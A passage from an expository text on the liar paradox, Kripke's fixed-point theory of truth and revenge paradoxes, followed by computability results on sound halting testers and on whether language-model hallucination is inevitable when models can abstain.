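| Not L | gap | gap |

The drawback of supervaluation is that we can no longer work out the status of a compound sentence from the statuses of its parts, as we could with Kleene's tables. An "or" sentence can be true when neither of its parts is, and "some sentence has this property" can be true when no particular sentence makes it true.

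Restricting the completions can make the effect stranger. Kripke considers counting only those in which the truth predicate's extension is a maximal consistent set, which contains exactly one of each sentence and its negation. "For every sentence, either it or its negation is true" is then true, although neither L nor its negation has a truth value at any fixed point. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (Dopico, Nicolai and Stern, 2025) sets out four versions of the scheme, which differ in the completions they allow.

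Any scheme that keeps excluded middle for L must allow a true "or" sentence with no true part. Otherwise, the truth of "L or not L" would make either L or its negation true, and each leads back to the contradiction. Dopico (2025), in *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic*, applies supervaluation to intuitionistic logic, in which "if P then P" is a law but "P or not P" is not. In one version, a true "or" sentence always has a true part, and a true "some" sentence always has a true instance.

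Supervaluation is also harder to capture in axioms. As Dopico and colleagues explain, the theory KF, named after Kripke and Solomon Feferman, describes the strong Kleene fixed points exactly. If we interpret its arithmetic in the standard way, an extension for "true" satisfies its axioms if and only if it comes from a fixed point. No theory describes the supervaluation fixed points this exactly, because they are too complex to define with such axioms. Andrea Cantini's theory VF comes close. *Axiomatic theories of supervaluational truth* (2024) notes that the fixed points of the version that allows only consistent completions satisfy VF, but so do other interpretations.

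Feferman complained that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning" is possible in strong Kleene logic. Hazen and Pelletier, who quote him, think the situation is less dire and propose adding a better "if". Their conditional is true whenever its first part is a gap or false, and otherwise has the same status as its second part. This works well for ordinary compound sentences, but it is not monotone, so it would break Kripke's construction. With the new "if", the sentence "if this sentence is true, then 0 = 1" would be true at stage 0, false at stage 1 and true again at stage 2. A usable conditional for a language with its own truth predicate has to be much more complicated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hartry Field's as a major step in that direction.

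Kripke did not choose between the two schemes. He doubted that there is a definite fact about which one natural language follows, and remarked that supervaluation is less attractive if sentences in the gap don't express anything logic could apply to. Strong Kleene logic has an advantage for judging sentences one at a time, because every true "or" sentence has a true part. Supervaluation is better for stating general laws about truth.

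### A language with its own truth predicate

At a fixed point of either kind, the extension of "true" contains exactly the true sentences, and the antiextension contains exactly the false sentences and the things that are not sentences. For every sentence P, therefore, P and "P is true" are both true, both false or both gaps. This equivalence is the construction's main achievement. Tarski's theorem rules it out for a classical language rich enough to describe its own sentences, but the theorem assumes that every sentence is true or false.

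The single truth predicate can also be used to define the predicates in Tarski's hierarchy, at least for its finite levels. Kripke defines the lowest one as "is true and does not contain the word 'true'". For L, the first half of this definition has no truth value, but the second half is false because L contains the word "true", so the whole is false by Kleene's tables. The new predicate therefore has no gaps, and the higher levels can be defined in the same way.

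Giving P and "P is true" the same status is weaker than satisfying the truth schema, which requires "P if and only if P is true" to be true for every P. In strong Kleene logic, the instance for L is a gap, because both sides are gaps. In supervaluation, the instance is false, because L means "L is not true" and the instance therefore amounts to "L is not true if and only if L is true", which is false in every completion. Both schemes still keep capture and release, the two rules that the liar argument used, for all sentences. These rules no longer lead to a contradiction, because L is never true and so the argument has no true premise to apply them to. For the same reason, nobody can truly say in this language that L is not true.

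## Why do gap theories face a new liar paradox?

Kripke's construction leaves the liar in a gap, and we can tell that it does because we are studying the language from outside. The trouble starts when a sentence mentions this status itself:

S: S is false or neither true nor false.

Suppose that every sentence is true, false or neither.

- If S is true, then S is false or neither, as it states, so it is not true.
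- If S is false, then the first half of S holds, so S is true.
- If S is neither, then the second half of S holds, so S is true.

S therefore cannot have any of the three statuses. S is a strengthened liar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Liar Paradox*, van Fraassen introduced this term in 1968 for the "not true" form of the liar, and later writers have more often used it for revenge paradoxes, which use the notion behind a solution to undermine that solution. S fits both uses. If true, false and neither are the only possibilities, "not true" covers the same sentences as "false or neither true nor false", so S is just L with "not true" spelled out.

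*Generalized Revenge* (Murzi and Rossi, 2020) quotes the philosopher Graham Priest's general method for building such sentences. Priest divides the sentences under any account of truth into the "Good Guys", which we should assert according to that account, and "the Rest". The new liar states that it belongs to the Rest. Priest concludes that this is the same paradox as the ordinary liar, because the method produces the ordinary liar when the Rest contains only false sentences. Rossi (2019) likewise argues for abandoning the distinction between standard and revenge paradoxes. On this view, a theory that deals with L but not S has not solved the liar paradox.

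### How Kripke's language avoids the strengthened liar

S can be written in Kripke's language, where "P is false" means that the negation of P is true, and it causes no contradiction. S is a gap at every fixed point, so "S is true" and "S is false" are gaps too. By Kleene's tables, anything we build from them with "not", "and" and "or" is also a gap. This includes "S is neither true nor false", which therefore isn't true, even though S is a gap.

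The phrase "not true" thus has two possible meanings, which differ only for gaps.

| Status of P | "P is not true" in Kripke's language | "P is not true" in the sense that holds of gaps | "P is a gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | false |
| gap | gap | true | true |
| false | true | true | false |

Kripke's language can express only the second column. No formula in it can match either of the last two columns for every sentence, because we could then use that formula to write a version of S that had no possible status. So the language avoids the paradox only because it cannot express it. *Intuitionism and the liar paradox* (2010) objects that this leaves out things we can prove. We can prove that the liar is neither true nor grounded, but the sentence that reports this is itself ungrounded, so it has no truth value in Kripke's scheme.

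The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its July 2026 revision, points out another problem. Inside the theory, "L is neither true nor false" is equivalent to "L is both true and false". The proof relies on always being able to exchange P for "P is true".

1. L is the sentence "L is not true". L is also exchangeable for "L is true". So "L is true" and "L is not true" are exchangeable for each other.
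2. "L is false" means that "not L" is true, which is exchangeable for "not L". Since L is "L is not true", "not L" amounts to "L is true".
3. All four claims, that L is true, not true, false or not false, are therefore exchangeable. Replacing both halves of "L is not true and L is not false" gives "L is true and L is false".

Both claims are gaps in Kripke's language, so the theory includes neither. But a philosopher who explains the theory by asserting, in its own language, that L is neither true nor false also asserts that L is both. Supervaluation doesn't solve this problem. In the version that allows only maximal consistent extensions for "true", every completion makes either L or its negation true, so "L is neither true nor false" is false.

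### Why a word for gaps breaks the construction

We could add the missing word as a new predicate, "gap", that follows the last column of the table. Let A again be "Snow is white". At stage 0 both lists are empty, so A is in neither of them and "A is a gap" is true. At stage 1 A is in the extension, so "A is a gap" is false. This change from true to false breaks the monotonicity on which Kripke's proof of a fixed point depended, and it happens because sentences stop being gaps as the lists fill up.

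The change happens once for A and causes no lasting problem, but it keeps happening without end for S when S is rewritten as "S is false or S is a gap".

| Stage | Status of S at the start | S comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gap | true |
| 1 | true | false |
| 2 | false | true |
| 3 | true | false |

Starting from different lists would not help, because S turns "true" into "false" and the other two statuses into "true", so no status leads back to itself. Gaps gave negation a fixed point, but they don't give one to the function for S. Adding a fourth or fifth status would not help either, because some function would still send each status to a different one, and a language that could express that function would have its own version of S.

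The word "gap" creates no paradox if we introduce it after the construction is finished and apply it only to sentences of the old language. "L is a gap" is then true. But this sentence belongs to a new, richer language, and describing the gaps of that language requires an even richer one. This is Tarski's hierarchy, which Kripke had hoped to avoid. He wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us" and admitted that the need to move to a richer language might be a weakness of his theory.

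### Rejecting a sentence without denying it

A gap theorist who cannot truly state that L is not true can still refuse to accept L. Terence Parsons and Hartry Field distinguish rejecting a sentence from denying it (accepting its negation), so they can reject both L and "not L". They can also reject "L is neither true nor false", which avoids committing them to the equivalent claim that L is both true and false.

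Rejection also differs from ignorance, but we can't tell them apart by asking about the simple sentence alone. People who don't know whether the number of stars is even accept neither "it is even" nor "it is not even", but they do accept "it is even or it is not even". A gap theorist who uses strong Kleene logic rejects "L", "not L" and "L or not L".

This reply is weak because rejecting a sentence is an act, and we often need to state the reason for it. Suppose Lois asserts L, and Clark wants to point out that she has said something untrue. If he says "What Lois said is not true", he asserts L himself and so agrees with her. He can shake his head, but he cannot use that gesture as part of a sentence such as "If what Lois said is defective, then so is half of this textbook". To say that, he needs a predicate that applies to defective sentences.

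The predicate "ought to be rejected" allows a new self-referential sentence, "You ought to reject this sentence." Suppose it is false. Then you ought to reject it, because you ought to reject falsehoods. But that is what the sentence states, so it seems to be true, and you ought to reject a sentence that you have just shown to be true. A gap theorist can block the argument by refusing to assume that the sentence is either true or false, but they then have to allow gaps in claims about what people ought to accept, as well as in claims about truth.

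### "Determinately true"

Another reply gives the liar a status that the theory can state. Field adds an operator, "determinately", which he defines using the special conditional of his theory. We may then assert that L is not determinately true. Since L is "L is not true" and this new claim is weaker, asserting it does not commit us to L. It does, however, supply the material for another sentence:

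L₁: L₁ is not determinately true.

If we asserted that L₁ is not determinately true, we would be asserting L₁. In Field's theory, anyone who asserts a sentence may also assert that it is determinately true, so we would contradict ourselves. Field therefore applies the "determinately" operator twice. Being determinately determinately true is a stronger condition, so denying it is a weaker claim, and we can safely assert that L₁ is not determinately determinately true. For the sentence L₂, "L₂ is not determinately determinately true", we need to apply the operator three times, and so on through infinitely many levels.

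Field's theory can therefore adequately describe each of these sentences, which Kripke's cannot, and it keeps a single truth predicate. Field thinks a series of "determinately" operators damages ordinary reasoning much less than a series of truth predicates would. That seems right for most purposes, because people say "true" constantly and hardly ever need to say how determinately true something is.

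Critics ask about the whole series of levels, because we would like to say that a sentence is indeterminate at some level without saying which. If the theory had a single notion that did this and followed the ordinary rules, it would also contain a sentence that denied its own determinate truth at every level, and the contradiction would return. Field calls a unified notion of indeterminacy "ultimately unintelligible", as Murzi and Rossi report. The reasoning is not obviously unfair. When we learn that no barber can shave exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves, we accept that he doesn't exist and don't complain that our language cannot describe him. But we don't need such a barber, whereas a reader of Field's theory needs some way to grasp what the sentences at all the levels have in common.

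Steinberg's review *Revenge of the Liar* (2009) reports critics' charge that Field's theory, like the standard replies, avoids inconsistency only by being expressively incomplete. Scambler's *Ineffability and Revenge* (2020) builds on work by Philip Welch and examines an "ineffable liar" specific to Field's theory. Field has continued to develop the conditional behind the operators, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists papers on it as recent as 2026.

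### Is the missing notion part of truth?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vann McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames have in effect replied that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which the truth predicate does not need to express. We need a truth predicate largely to endorse sentences we cannot list, as in "Everything that follows from this theory is true", and Kripke's predicate lets us do this without a word for gaps.

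This is a good defence of Kripke's predicate as a tool for making general claims. It does poorly as a defence of the larger project of a language that describes its own workings, because gap theorists explain why L is harmless using the notion that the language leaves out.

Another option is to restore two-valued logic once Kripke's construction has finished. We keep the extension of "true" and count everything outside it as not true, which closes the gap. "L is not true" is now true, as the gap theorist wanted to say. But L is that very sentence, so the theory includes both L and the claim that L is not true. The axiomatic theory KF gives the same result if we add the axiom that no sentence is both true and false. If we instead add the axiom that every sentence is true or false, the result is reversed, and KF refutes L while proving that L is true.

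William Reinhardt, and more recently Andrew Bacon, found that the problem is general. Suppose that a theory in classical logic has some predicate, "healthy", for the sentences that obey Tarski's truth schema. Consider:

J: J is not both healthy and true.

If J is healthy, the schema applies to it, so J is true exactly when J holds. But if J is healthy, J also holds exactly when J is not true. This is a contradiction, so J is not healthy. It follows that J is not both healthy and true, which is what J states. The theory therefore proves both J and that J is unhealthy.

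This is consistent as long as the theory doesn't include the rule that whatever it proves is healthy. In *Visibility Theory* (2026), one can prove both the sentence "I am neither true nor step-identical", where "step-identical" is a technical kind of good behaviour, and the claim that this sentence is not true. The paper calls this result desirable. Still, a model that reported the theorems of such a theory would assert a sentence and then, if asked whether that sentence was true, answer no.

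### A change of context

Contextualists accept both halves of the revenge argument, that the liar is defective and that it is therefore not true. They also explain how we can conclude this in the liar's own words. Charles Parsons puts the problem in terms of propositions, the contents that sentences express. If the sentence "This sentence does not express a true proposition" expresses no proposition, then it does not express a true one. But that is what the sentence states, so it seems to have expressed a true proposition after all.

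Parsons's solution is that the range of propositions under discussion grows during the argument. Ordinary speech often depends on a range set by context, since "everyone is here" rarely covers everyone in the world. At the start of the argument, the range contains no proposition for the liar to express, but by the end it contains one that the same words can express. Michael Glanzberg has developed this account further. Tyler Burge instead attaches a hidden index to the word "true". If the liar means "this sentence is not true₁", it is defective at level 1, and our later conclusion that it is true uses a broader predicate, true₂. Burge proposes that the conversation, rather than the speaker, determines the index, in whatever way lets us interpret what people say coherently. Gaifman, whose two-line example came up earlier, has questioned whether this conversational mechanism contributes anything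 substantial to Burge's account.

The contextualist reply explains why the reasoning from "it is defective" to "so it is not true" seems sound at each step, which the other replies leave puzzling. Its evidence is thinner. A hidden index in the English word "true" would remove the paradox, but that alone does not show that the word has one. The reply also faces an obvious new liar sentence, "This sentence is not true in any context". Contextualists have to say that "any context" never covers absolutely all contexts. Glanzberg argues that this limit applies to every use of "all", not only to talk about truth, because no quantifier is completely unrestricted. Rossi thinks contextualism does not need so strong a claim.

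### True contradictions

Priest accepts the conclusion that the liar is both true and not true. The view that some sentences are both is called dialetheism. In classical logic a single contradiction implies every sentence, so Priest uses a logic called LP, which drops this rule but keeps excluded middle. The two lists for LP cover every sentence and may overlap, whereas Kripke's never overlap and leave some sentences out. A sentence on both lists is called a glut.

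Dialetheists seem to have no difficulty describing the liar, since they assert "L is true and L is false". The equivalence above is not a problem for them either, because they can accept both "neither" and "both". Their difficulty is with ordinary sentences. "Snow is white" is true and not false, and we would like to say that it is *only* true, to rule out its being a glut. Saying "it is true and it is not false" is too weak to do this, because "L is not false" is exchangeable for L, so a dialetheist who accepts L also accepts that L is true and not false.

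We could add a stronger predicate, "only true", that is true of sentences that are true and not gluts, and false of all others. If the sentence "This sentence is not only true" is only true, then it is false. If it is a glut or only false, then it is only true. As in the table for S, whichever status we give the sentence, it turns out to have a different one. Greg Littmann, Keith Simmons and Stewart Shapiro have objected that a dialetheist cannot say what normal sentences are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this is a real problem, but lacking a word for "only true" seems at least as serious as lacking a word for "gap".

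Curry's paradox is a separate problem for dialetheists. It uses a sentence such as "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 0". Calling this sentence a glut would make it true, so its first half would be true as well. If we can infer the second half of a true conditional from its first half, we could then prove that 1 = 0. A dialetheist whose conditional allows this inference must therefore treat the sentence differently from the liar, even though the two look similar.

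### Murzi and Rossi's recipe for revenge

Defenders of each of these theories have a reply to the complaint that their theory lacks some notion of truth or determinacy, usually that the notion belongs to classical logic and begs the question. Murzi and Rossi therefore build their paradox from a notion that the theories already rely on. Non-classical logicians want to keep classical mathematics, so they distinguish sentences for which classical reasoning is safe from those for which it leads to absurdity. In a gap theory, we may reason classically about P once we have "P or not P". We can call P paradoxical if assuming "P or not P" leads to absurdity, as it does for L. Murzi and Rossi propose two rules.

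- Introduction: if "P or not P" leads to an absurdity, conclude that P is paradoxical.
- Elimination: if P is paradoxical and "P or not P" holds, conclude an absurdity.

Their sentence for gap theories is "If this sentence is true, it is paradoxical". With Kleene's "if", this amounts to:

R: R is not true, or R is paradoxical.

1. Assume "R or not R". If "not R" held, both halves of R would be false, so R would be true, which is impossible. So R holds.
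2. Since R holds, it is true. Its first half is therefore false, so its second half must hold, and R is paradoxical.
3. By elimination, R's being paradoxical and the assumption in step 1 give an absurdity.
4. We have derived an absurdity from "R or not R", so by introduction R is paradoxical, this time without any assumption.
5. This is the second half of R, so R holds, and therefore "R or not R" holds.
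6. By elimination, we get an absurdity without any assumption.

The argument never assumes excluded middle for R without justification, so the usual defence of gap theories does not stop it. A similar argument works for other families of theories, including two that change the general rules of proof and keep more of the classical rules for "not" and "if". For some of these, the argument uses the opposite notion, "unparadoxical".

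| What the theory gives up | Notion used | Revenge sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded middle | paradoxical | If this sentence is true, it is paradoxical |
| The rule that a contradiction implies everything | unparadoxical | This sentence is not true, and it is unparadoxical |
| Counting two uses of a premise as one | paradoxical | If this sentence is true, it is paradoxical |
| Joining two proofs into a longer one | unparadoxical | This sentence is not true, and it is unparadoxical |

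Murzi and Rossi (2021), in *Non-reflexivity and Revenge*, extend the method to theories that restrict the rule that every sentence follows from itself.

The recipe depends on its two rules, and critics have concentrated on these. Nava argues in *Dissolving the paradoxicality paradox* that we should not expect both rules to hold without restriction in a strong Kleene theory on any reading of "paradoxical". For example, "P is paradoxical" could mean that the theory can derive an absurdity from "P or not P". The introduction rule is then harmless, because a theory with enough arithmetic can record its own derivations. But the elimination rule would commit the theory to the claim that if it can derive an absurdity, the absurdity holds. This claim states the theory's own consistency, and by Löb's theorem a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove it.

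Murzi and Rossi anticipated this objection. They reply that "paradoxical" is a basic notion governed by both rules, as truth is in these theories, and that anyone who insists on unrestricted rules for truth must accept them here too. They add that one could equally define a restricted truth predicate in arithmetic and then give up the rules for truth, which Field and Priest decline to do. This comparison has some force against Field and Priest. But Murzi and Rossi introduced paradoxicality as a fact about what follows in a given theory, and a theory can prove only some such facts about itself, whether or not it contains a truth predicate, so Nava's reply seems better.

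A gap theorist could also imitate Field's series of operators by introducing ever stronger predicates for paradoxicality. Murzi and Rossi answer that Kripke's objection to Tarski's levels would then apply. If Dean says that everything Nixon says is paradoxical, and Nixon says the same about Dean, each needs a stronger predicate than the other, which is impossible.

Lucas Rosenblatt has defended the theories differently, by arguing that they can express other, adequate notions of paradoxicality that do not lead to paradox. In *Revenge*, Murzi (2021) answers that this splits paradoxicality into fragments, much as Tarski split truth into levels. Even if the recipe fails as a refutation, then, the theories that survive it have to give up a single, unrestricted notion of paradoxicality, the defect they were meant to diagnose.

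### Silence and the answer "indeterminate"

For a model, rejecting L without denying it corresponds to giving no answer. Without an answer, there is no claim about L to turn into a new liar. But the user also doesn't learn that L is not true, and has to ask about "L or not L" to find out whether the model gives no answer because it lacks information or because it rejects L.

When a model prints "indeterminate" for L, whether that answer is true depends on the language the label belongs to. If the label means "neither true nor false" in Kripke's own language, the answer has no truth value. If the label belongs to a richer language than the questions do, the answer can be true, but only until someone uses the label in a question. Field's operators fit this model best. "Not determinately true" correctly describes L, but the model needs a further label from the series to answer a question that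 uses that description. The contextualist's reply fits a model that gives one answer now and comments on it later, as M did on Monday and Tuesday.

All of these replies were designed for sentences about truth, and a program is in a worse position than Kripke's language when the sentence is about the program's own answers. *Truth and the liar paradox* (2011) gives the example "This sentence does not evaluate as true at any stage of Kripke's construction". If this could be written in arithmetic, without the word "true", it would have a truth value at stage 0. If it were true, the construction would evaluate it as true, so it would be false. If it were false, the construction would never evaluate it as true, so it would be true. Arithmetic therefore has no formula for which sentences come out true in the construction, so the contradiction does not arise in Kripke's language.

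Arithmetic has a formula for what M prints, so nobody can protect M by leaving the words for its answers out of the language. The diagonal sentence D has an ordinary truth value, so "indeterminate" is false of it at every level of Field's series, and so is "both true and false".

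## How much must an error-free system leave unanswered?

A model that abstains on its diagonal sentence leaves only one question unanswered, but a sound model may also have to decline many others, including some that do not mention the model. The halting problem is the standard setting for studying these unanswered questions. Every program either eventually stops or runs forever, but no program can correctly determine which in every case.

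### A halting tester that is never wrong

*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) calls a program a three-way tester if it takes the text of any program and prints "halts", "runs forever" or "?". The tester always stops, and its definite answers are always correct. The simplest one prints "?" for everything. A better one simulates the given program for a limited number of steps. If the program stops within the limit, the tester prints "halts". If the program returns to an earlier configuration, with the same values for all its variables and the same next instruction, it will repeat forever, so the tester prints "runs forever". Otherwise it prints "?". Valmari considers a limit of 9^(9^n) steps, where n is the length of the program and its input. When n is 2, this is about 10^77 steps.

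Even a tester this patient misses something. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program P that computes its own text, runs H on that text and then does the following:

- If H prints "halts", P goes into an endless loop.
- If H prints "runs forever", P stops.
- If H prints "?", P goes into an endless loop.

Either definite answer would be wrong, so H must print "?", and P therefore runs forever. We can add this result to the tester. Let H₂ be a program that compares its input with the text of P, prints "runs forever" if they match, and otherwise runs H. H₂ is sound and answers one more question than H, which is possible because P calls H, not H₂. But another program, P₂, calls H₂ and does the opposite of what it predicts, so H₂ must print "?" for P₂. We can add the answer for P₂ to get H₃, and so on. Valmari concludes that every tester misses infinitely many programs, though for any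 given program some tester has the answer.

We can also add the whole series at once. Each program in it contains the text of the one before, so each is longer than the last. A tester can generate them in order until they are longer than the text it was given, and check whether that text is among them. This tester is sound and answers "runs forever" for P, P₂, P₃ and all the rest. But it is also a program, so another program can consult it and do the opposite of what it answers. Field's "determinately" operators also formed a series that continued past every level, but here each question a tester leaves unanswered has an ordinary true answer.

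If we change P so that it halts when H prints "?", H must still print "?", and P now halts. Every three-way tester therefore prints "?" for some programs that halt and some that don't.

Extending coverage also makes the tester longer. Valmari shows that a tester which answers for every program of up to n characters must itself have at least n characters, minus a constant. Let Q be a program that goes through all texts in order of length, simulates each program that the tester classifies as halting, and stops at the first text for which the tester answers "?". There is such a text, so Q stops. Before stopping, Q simulates every halting program of up to n characters to completion, so it runs longer than any of them and must have more than n characters. Q is the tester plus a fixed amount of code, so the tester can fall short of n characters by at most that amount.

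### A set of questions that no sound system covers

So far, we have found the missed programs one at a time, and each tester has missed different ones. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Takuma Imamura describes whole sets of questions that no sound system can cover. Imamura applies a known theorem of computability theory to systems that can abstain, and does not claim a new one.

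The system is a function F that answers every question with Yes, No or Abstain. Imamura calls a wrong Yes or No a hallucination, so a sound system is one that never hallucinates. F covers a set of questions if it answers each of them Yes or No.

Let A and B be sets with no members in common. A set separates A from B if it contains all of A and none of B. A and B are computably inseparable if no program can decide membership in any set that separates them. For example, let A contain the programs that print 1 and stop, and let B contain those that print 0 and stop. Suppose that a program C always answers "in" or "out", with "in" for everything in A and "out" for everything in B. We can then write a program P that runs C on P's own text, prints 0 and stops if C answers "in", and prints 1 and stops if C answers "out". Either answer is wrong about P, so C cannot exist.

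Imamura's lemma is that an abstaining system induces a separating set. If F answers Yes to everything in A and No to everything in B, then the set of things to which it answers Yes separates A from B, because it contains all of A and nothing from B. Anything on which F abstains falls outside the set.

Let A and B be computably inseparable sets whose members a program can list, and let S be the set of everything outside B. No computable system can be sound on the questions "Is x in S?" and also cover both A and B.

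1. Everything in A is in S, so a sound system that covers A answers Yes throughout A.
2. Nothing in B is in S, so a sound system that covers B answers No throughout B.
3. By the lemma, the system's Yes answers separate A from B.
4. The system always gives one of its three answers, so a program could decide this separating set by running the system. But A and B are computably inseparable, so no such program exists.

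In the example, the system must judge whether each program avoids printing 0. A sound system must abstain on some programs that print 0 or 1 and then stop, even though running them would reveal the answer. Imamura proves the theorem for every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks sets by how hard they are to decide. Even a system that could consult a perfect halting tester would therefore face the same limit on harder sets.

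Imamura's main example is a consistent theory T that contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's incompleteness theorem and whose axioms a program can list. T proves some sentences, refutes others by proving their negations, and leaves the rest open. A sound computable system must leave more than the open sentences unanswered. The provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable, so no computable system can answer Yes to all the provable ones and No to all the refutable ones, however it treats the open ones.

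T can follow any finite computation step by step. So if a program prints 1 and stops, T proves the sentence "this program prints 1", and if it prints 0 and stops, T refutes that sentence. An error-free system that answered every question T settles could therefore separate the programs that print 1 from those that print 0. Having another program rephrase the questions first would not help.

The system must miss infinitely many of the sentences that T settles. If it missed only finitely many, we could add them to it as a list and get an error-free system that misses none, which the theorem rules out. The theorem does not establish which sentences the system misses or what share they make up. Imamura writes that the range of guaranteed correct answers "may have to be sharply restricted", but the theorem is also compatible with missing only a few sentences in every million.

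### Abstaining and never halting

A simple program can answer every question T settles. It goes through all possible proofs in order, printing Yes if it finds a proof of the sentence and No if it finds a proof of the negation. This does not contradict the theorem, because the program never abstains. If the sentence is open, it searches forever. A user who is still waiting after a year can't tell whether no proof exists or the program hasn't reached one yet.

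Abstaining and running forever have different consequences when a program is built to contradict a three-answer system. The program runs the system on its own code, then prints 0 if the system answers Yes and 1 if it answers No or Abstain. If the system abstains, the program prints 1 and stops, so it belongs to A and the system has failed to cover A. If the system runs forever, so does the program, which then belongs to neither A nor B.

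*Dense computability, upper cones, and minimal pairs* (2018) notes that we can always turn a visible abstention into an endless loop. Doing the reverse can leave many more questions unanswered. The density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as n grows, of the share of numbers below n that belong to the set. In *Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density*, Jockusch and Schupp (2010) prove that there is a set W of density 1 whose members a program can list, but which has no decidable subset of density 1. A program that lists W and prints Yes when x appears is never wrong about whether x is in W, and it answers almost every such question. Suppose instead that an error-free system must always respond, either with an answer or by abstaining. Its Yes answers form a decidable subset of W, so they do not have density 1. It can correctly answer No only for numbers outside W,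 and those have density 0. The share of questions on which it abstains therefore does not tend to zero.

Any deployed model has a limit on its running time or output length. A search that reaches the limit unfinished becomes an abstention, so the theorem applies to the model. Without the limit, the problem would still arise, but for harder questions. Imamura shows that systems allowed to run forever cannot soundly cover certain pairs of sets whose members a program could list only with the help of a perfect halting tester.

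### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid all false answers. They represent the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input, and a language model as a program that always halts. Training the model on more and more pairs of inputs and correct outputs takes it through a series of states. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, in each state, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

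The proof is a diagonal argument. Take any family of models that a program can list, such as all models that run in polynomial time. List all their states as h₀, h₁, h₂, … and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. For each i, let f(sᵢ) be any string that differs from the outputs of all the states from h₀ to hᵢ for sᵢ. The state h₅, for example, is then wrong about s₅ and every later input, and in the same way every state is wrong infinitely often. A single model is a family with one member, so for every model there is a computable f about which it is wrong infinitely often, however long it trains.

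This proof defines the ground truth, f, after the models are given, and chooses it to contradict them. It shows that every model is wrong in some possible world, but that world need not be ours. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, but this does not establish that the real world contains the particular f that a given model gets wrong. The sentence D is better evidence because it is about what an actual model prints, but it guarantees an error only if the model has to give a definite answer.

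It is unclear whether Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as an error. Their definition does, because it treats any output other than the correct answer, f(s), as a hallucination. But in their discussion they say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their result is about "useful" models. A useful model may say "I don't know" any number of times, but it must eventually answer some question from outside its training data. One of their experiments also accepted abstention. They showed five models from the Llama and GPT families examples of an unfamiliar ordering of strings, then asked about strings that were not all in the examples. A model passed if it answered every question correctly or replied "unknown" to all of them. None passed, though the models dated from 2023 and 2024.

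The theorem is much weaker if the model may abstain. No choice of f can make a model wrong about an input on which it abstains. If the model gives a definite answer to a new question, some f that fits the training data makes that answer wrong, but this is true of any answer the data do not settle, and showing it does not require a diagonal argument. The tester H answers infinitely many new questions without error because it works out each answer from the program's text instead of generalising from examples. Xu and colleagues allow for such cases by restricting their conclusion to models trained only on input-output pairs, and they say that their theorem does not apply to models with external knowledge or tools.

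Other papers treat abstention as a failure. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, write that refusing an undecidable question "reveals incompleteness", while attempting an answer "inevitably leads to hallucination". The second claim is too strong, since H attempts many such questions and is never wrong. Their theorem about the halting problem covers only models that output 0 or 1. Such a model must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, correcting those answers would produce a perfect halting tester, which cannot exist. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* measures error by how little probability a model gives to the correct answer, so a model that is certain to say "I don't know" does as badly as one that is certain to give the wrong answer.

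Imamura's terms are more useful here because they separate missing answers from false ones, and only false ones can mislead someone. On this view, ordinary undecidability is why a model that must always answer can't avoid errors. If the model can abstain, it instead faces a trade-off between soundness and coverage. Kalai and colleagues' complaint that benchmarks reward guessing is a separate matter, because it also applies to decidable questions.

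### Infinitely many errors with a small probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice. They first strengthen it by showing that a single assignment of acceptable answers can make every language model wrong about infinitely many inputs. They then prove that, for any assignment of acceptable answers and any probability distribution over inputs, a suitable training method can make the probability of error as small as we like, given enough correct training data.

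The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many errors, but the probability that a user asks one of those other questions is less than one in a million.

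The training method in the proof is rote memorisation. The model stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough data, it has stored nearly all the short questions, and long ones are rare. Suzuki and colleagues count the empty string as a hallucination unless it happens to be an acceptable answer. But an empty string contains no claim, and the stored answers are all correct, so this model never outputs anything false. So the proof actually shows that a sound model's coverage of the questions people ask can approach 100%.

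Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend this method, and they admit that it can need a huge amount of data, which grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters. They also show that no method can do much better without further assumptions about language. They conclude that when hallucinations are a problem in practice, we should blame the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

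This seems right for ordinary factual questions. The diagonal argument cannot explain why a model gets a stranger's birthday wrong. But the theorem fixes the acceptable answers before training begins, while the correct answer to D depends on the model that training produces. If someone asks D often, collecting more old answers to it won't help unless the acceptable answers include a blank, which the definition allows. Suzuki and colleagues accept "It can be neither proved nor disproved under ZFC", the standard axioms of set theory, as an answer to whether the continuum hypothesis is true.

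### How large is the loss?

One way to measure the loss is to ask what share of all programs of a given size a sound tester leaves unanswered, and how that share changes as the size grows. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, found a common model of computation in which this share tends to zero. Their machine has n states and a tape that begins at a left edge and extends endlessly to the right. A program is a table that lists, for each state and tape symbol, what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The tester runs the program for at most n steps. It answers if the machine halts or falls off the left edge before repeating a state, and otherwise abstains.

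If we fill in a large table at random, the machine almost certainly enters a new state at each of its early steps, and the entry for a new state is equally likely to move it left or right. Its position therefore follows a random walk. Pólya proved that such a walk reaches the edge with probability 1, so almost all large programs fall off the tape before they repeat a state. Hamkins and Miasnikov count falling off the tape as not halting.

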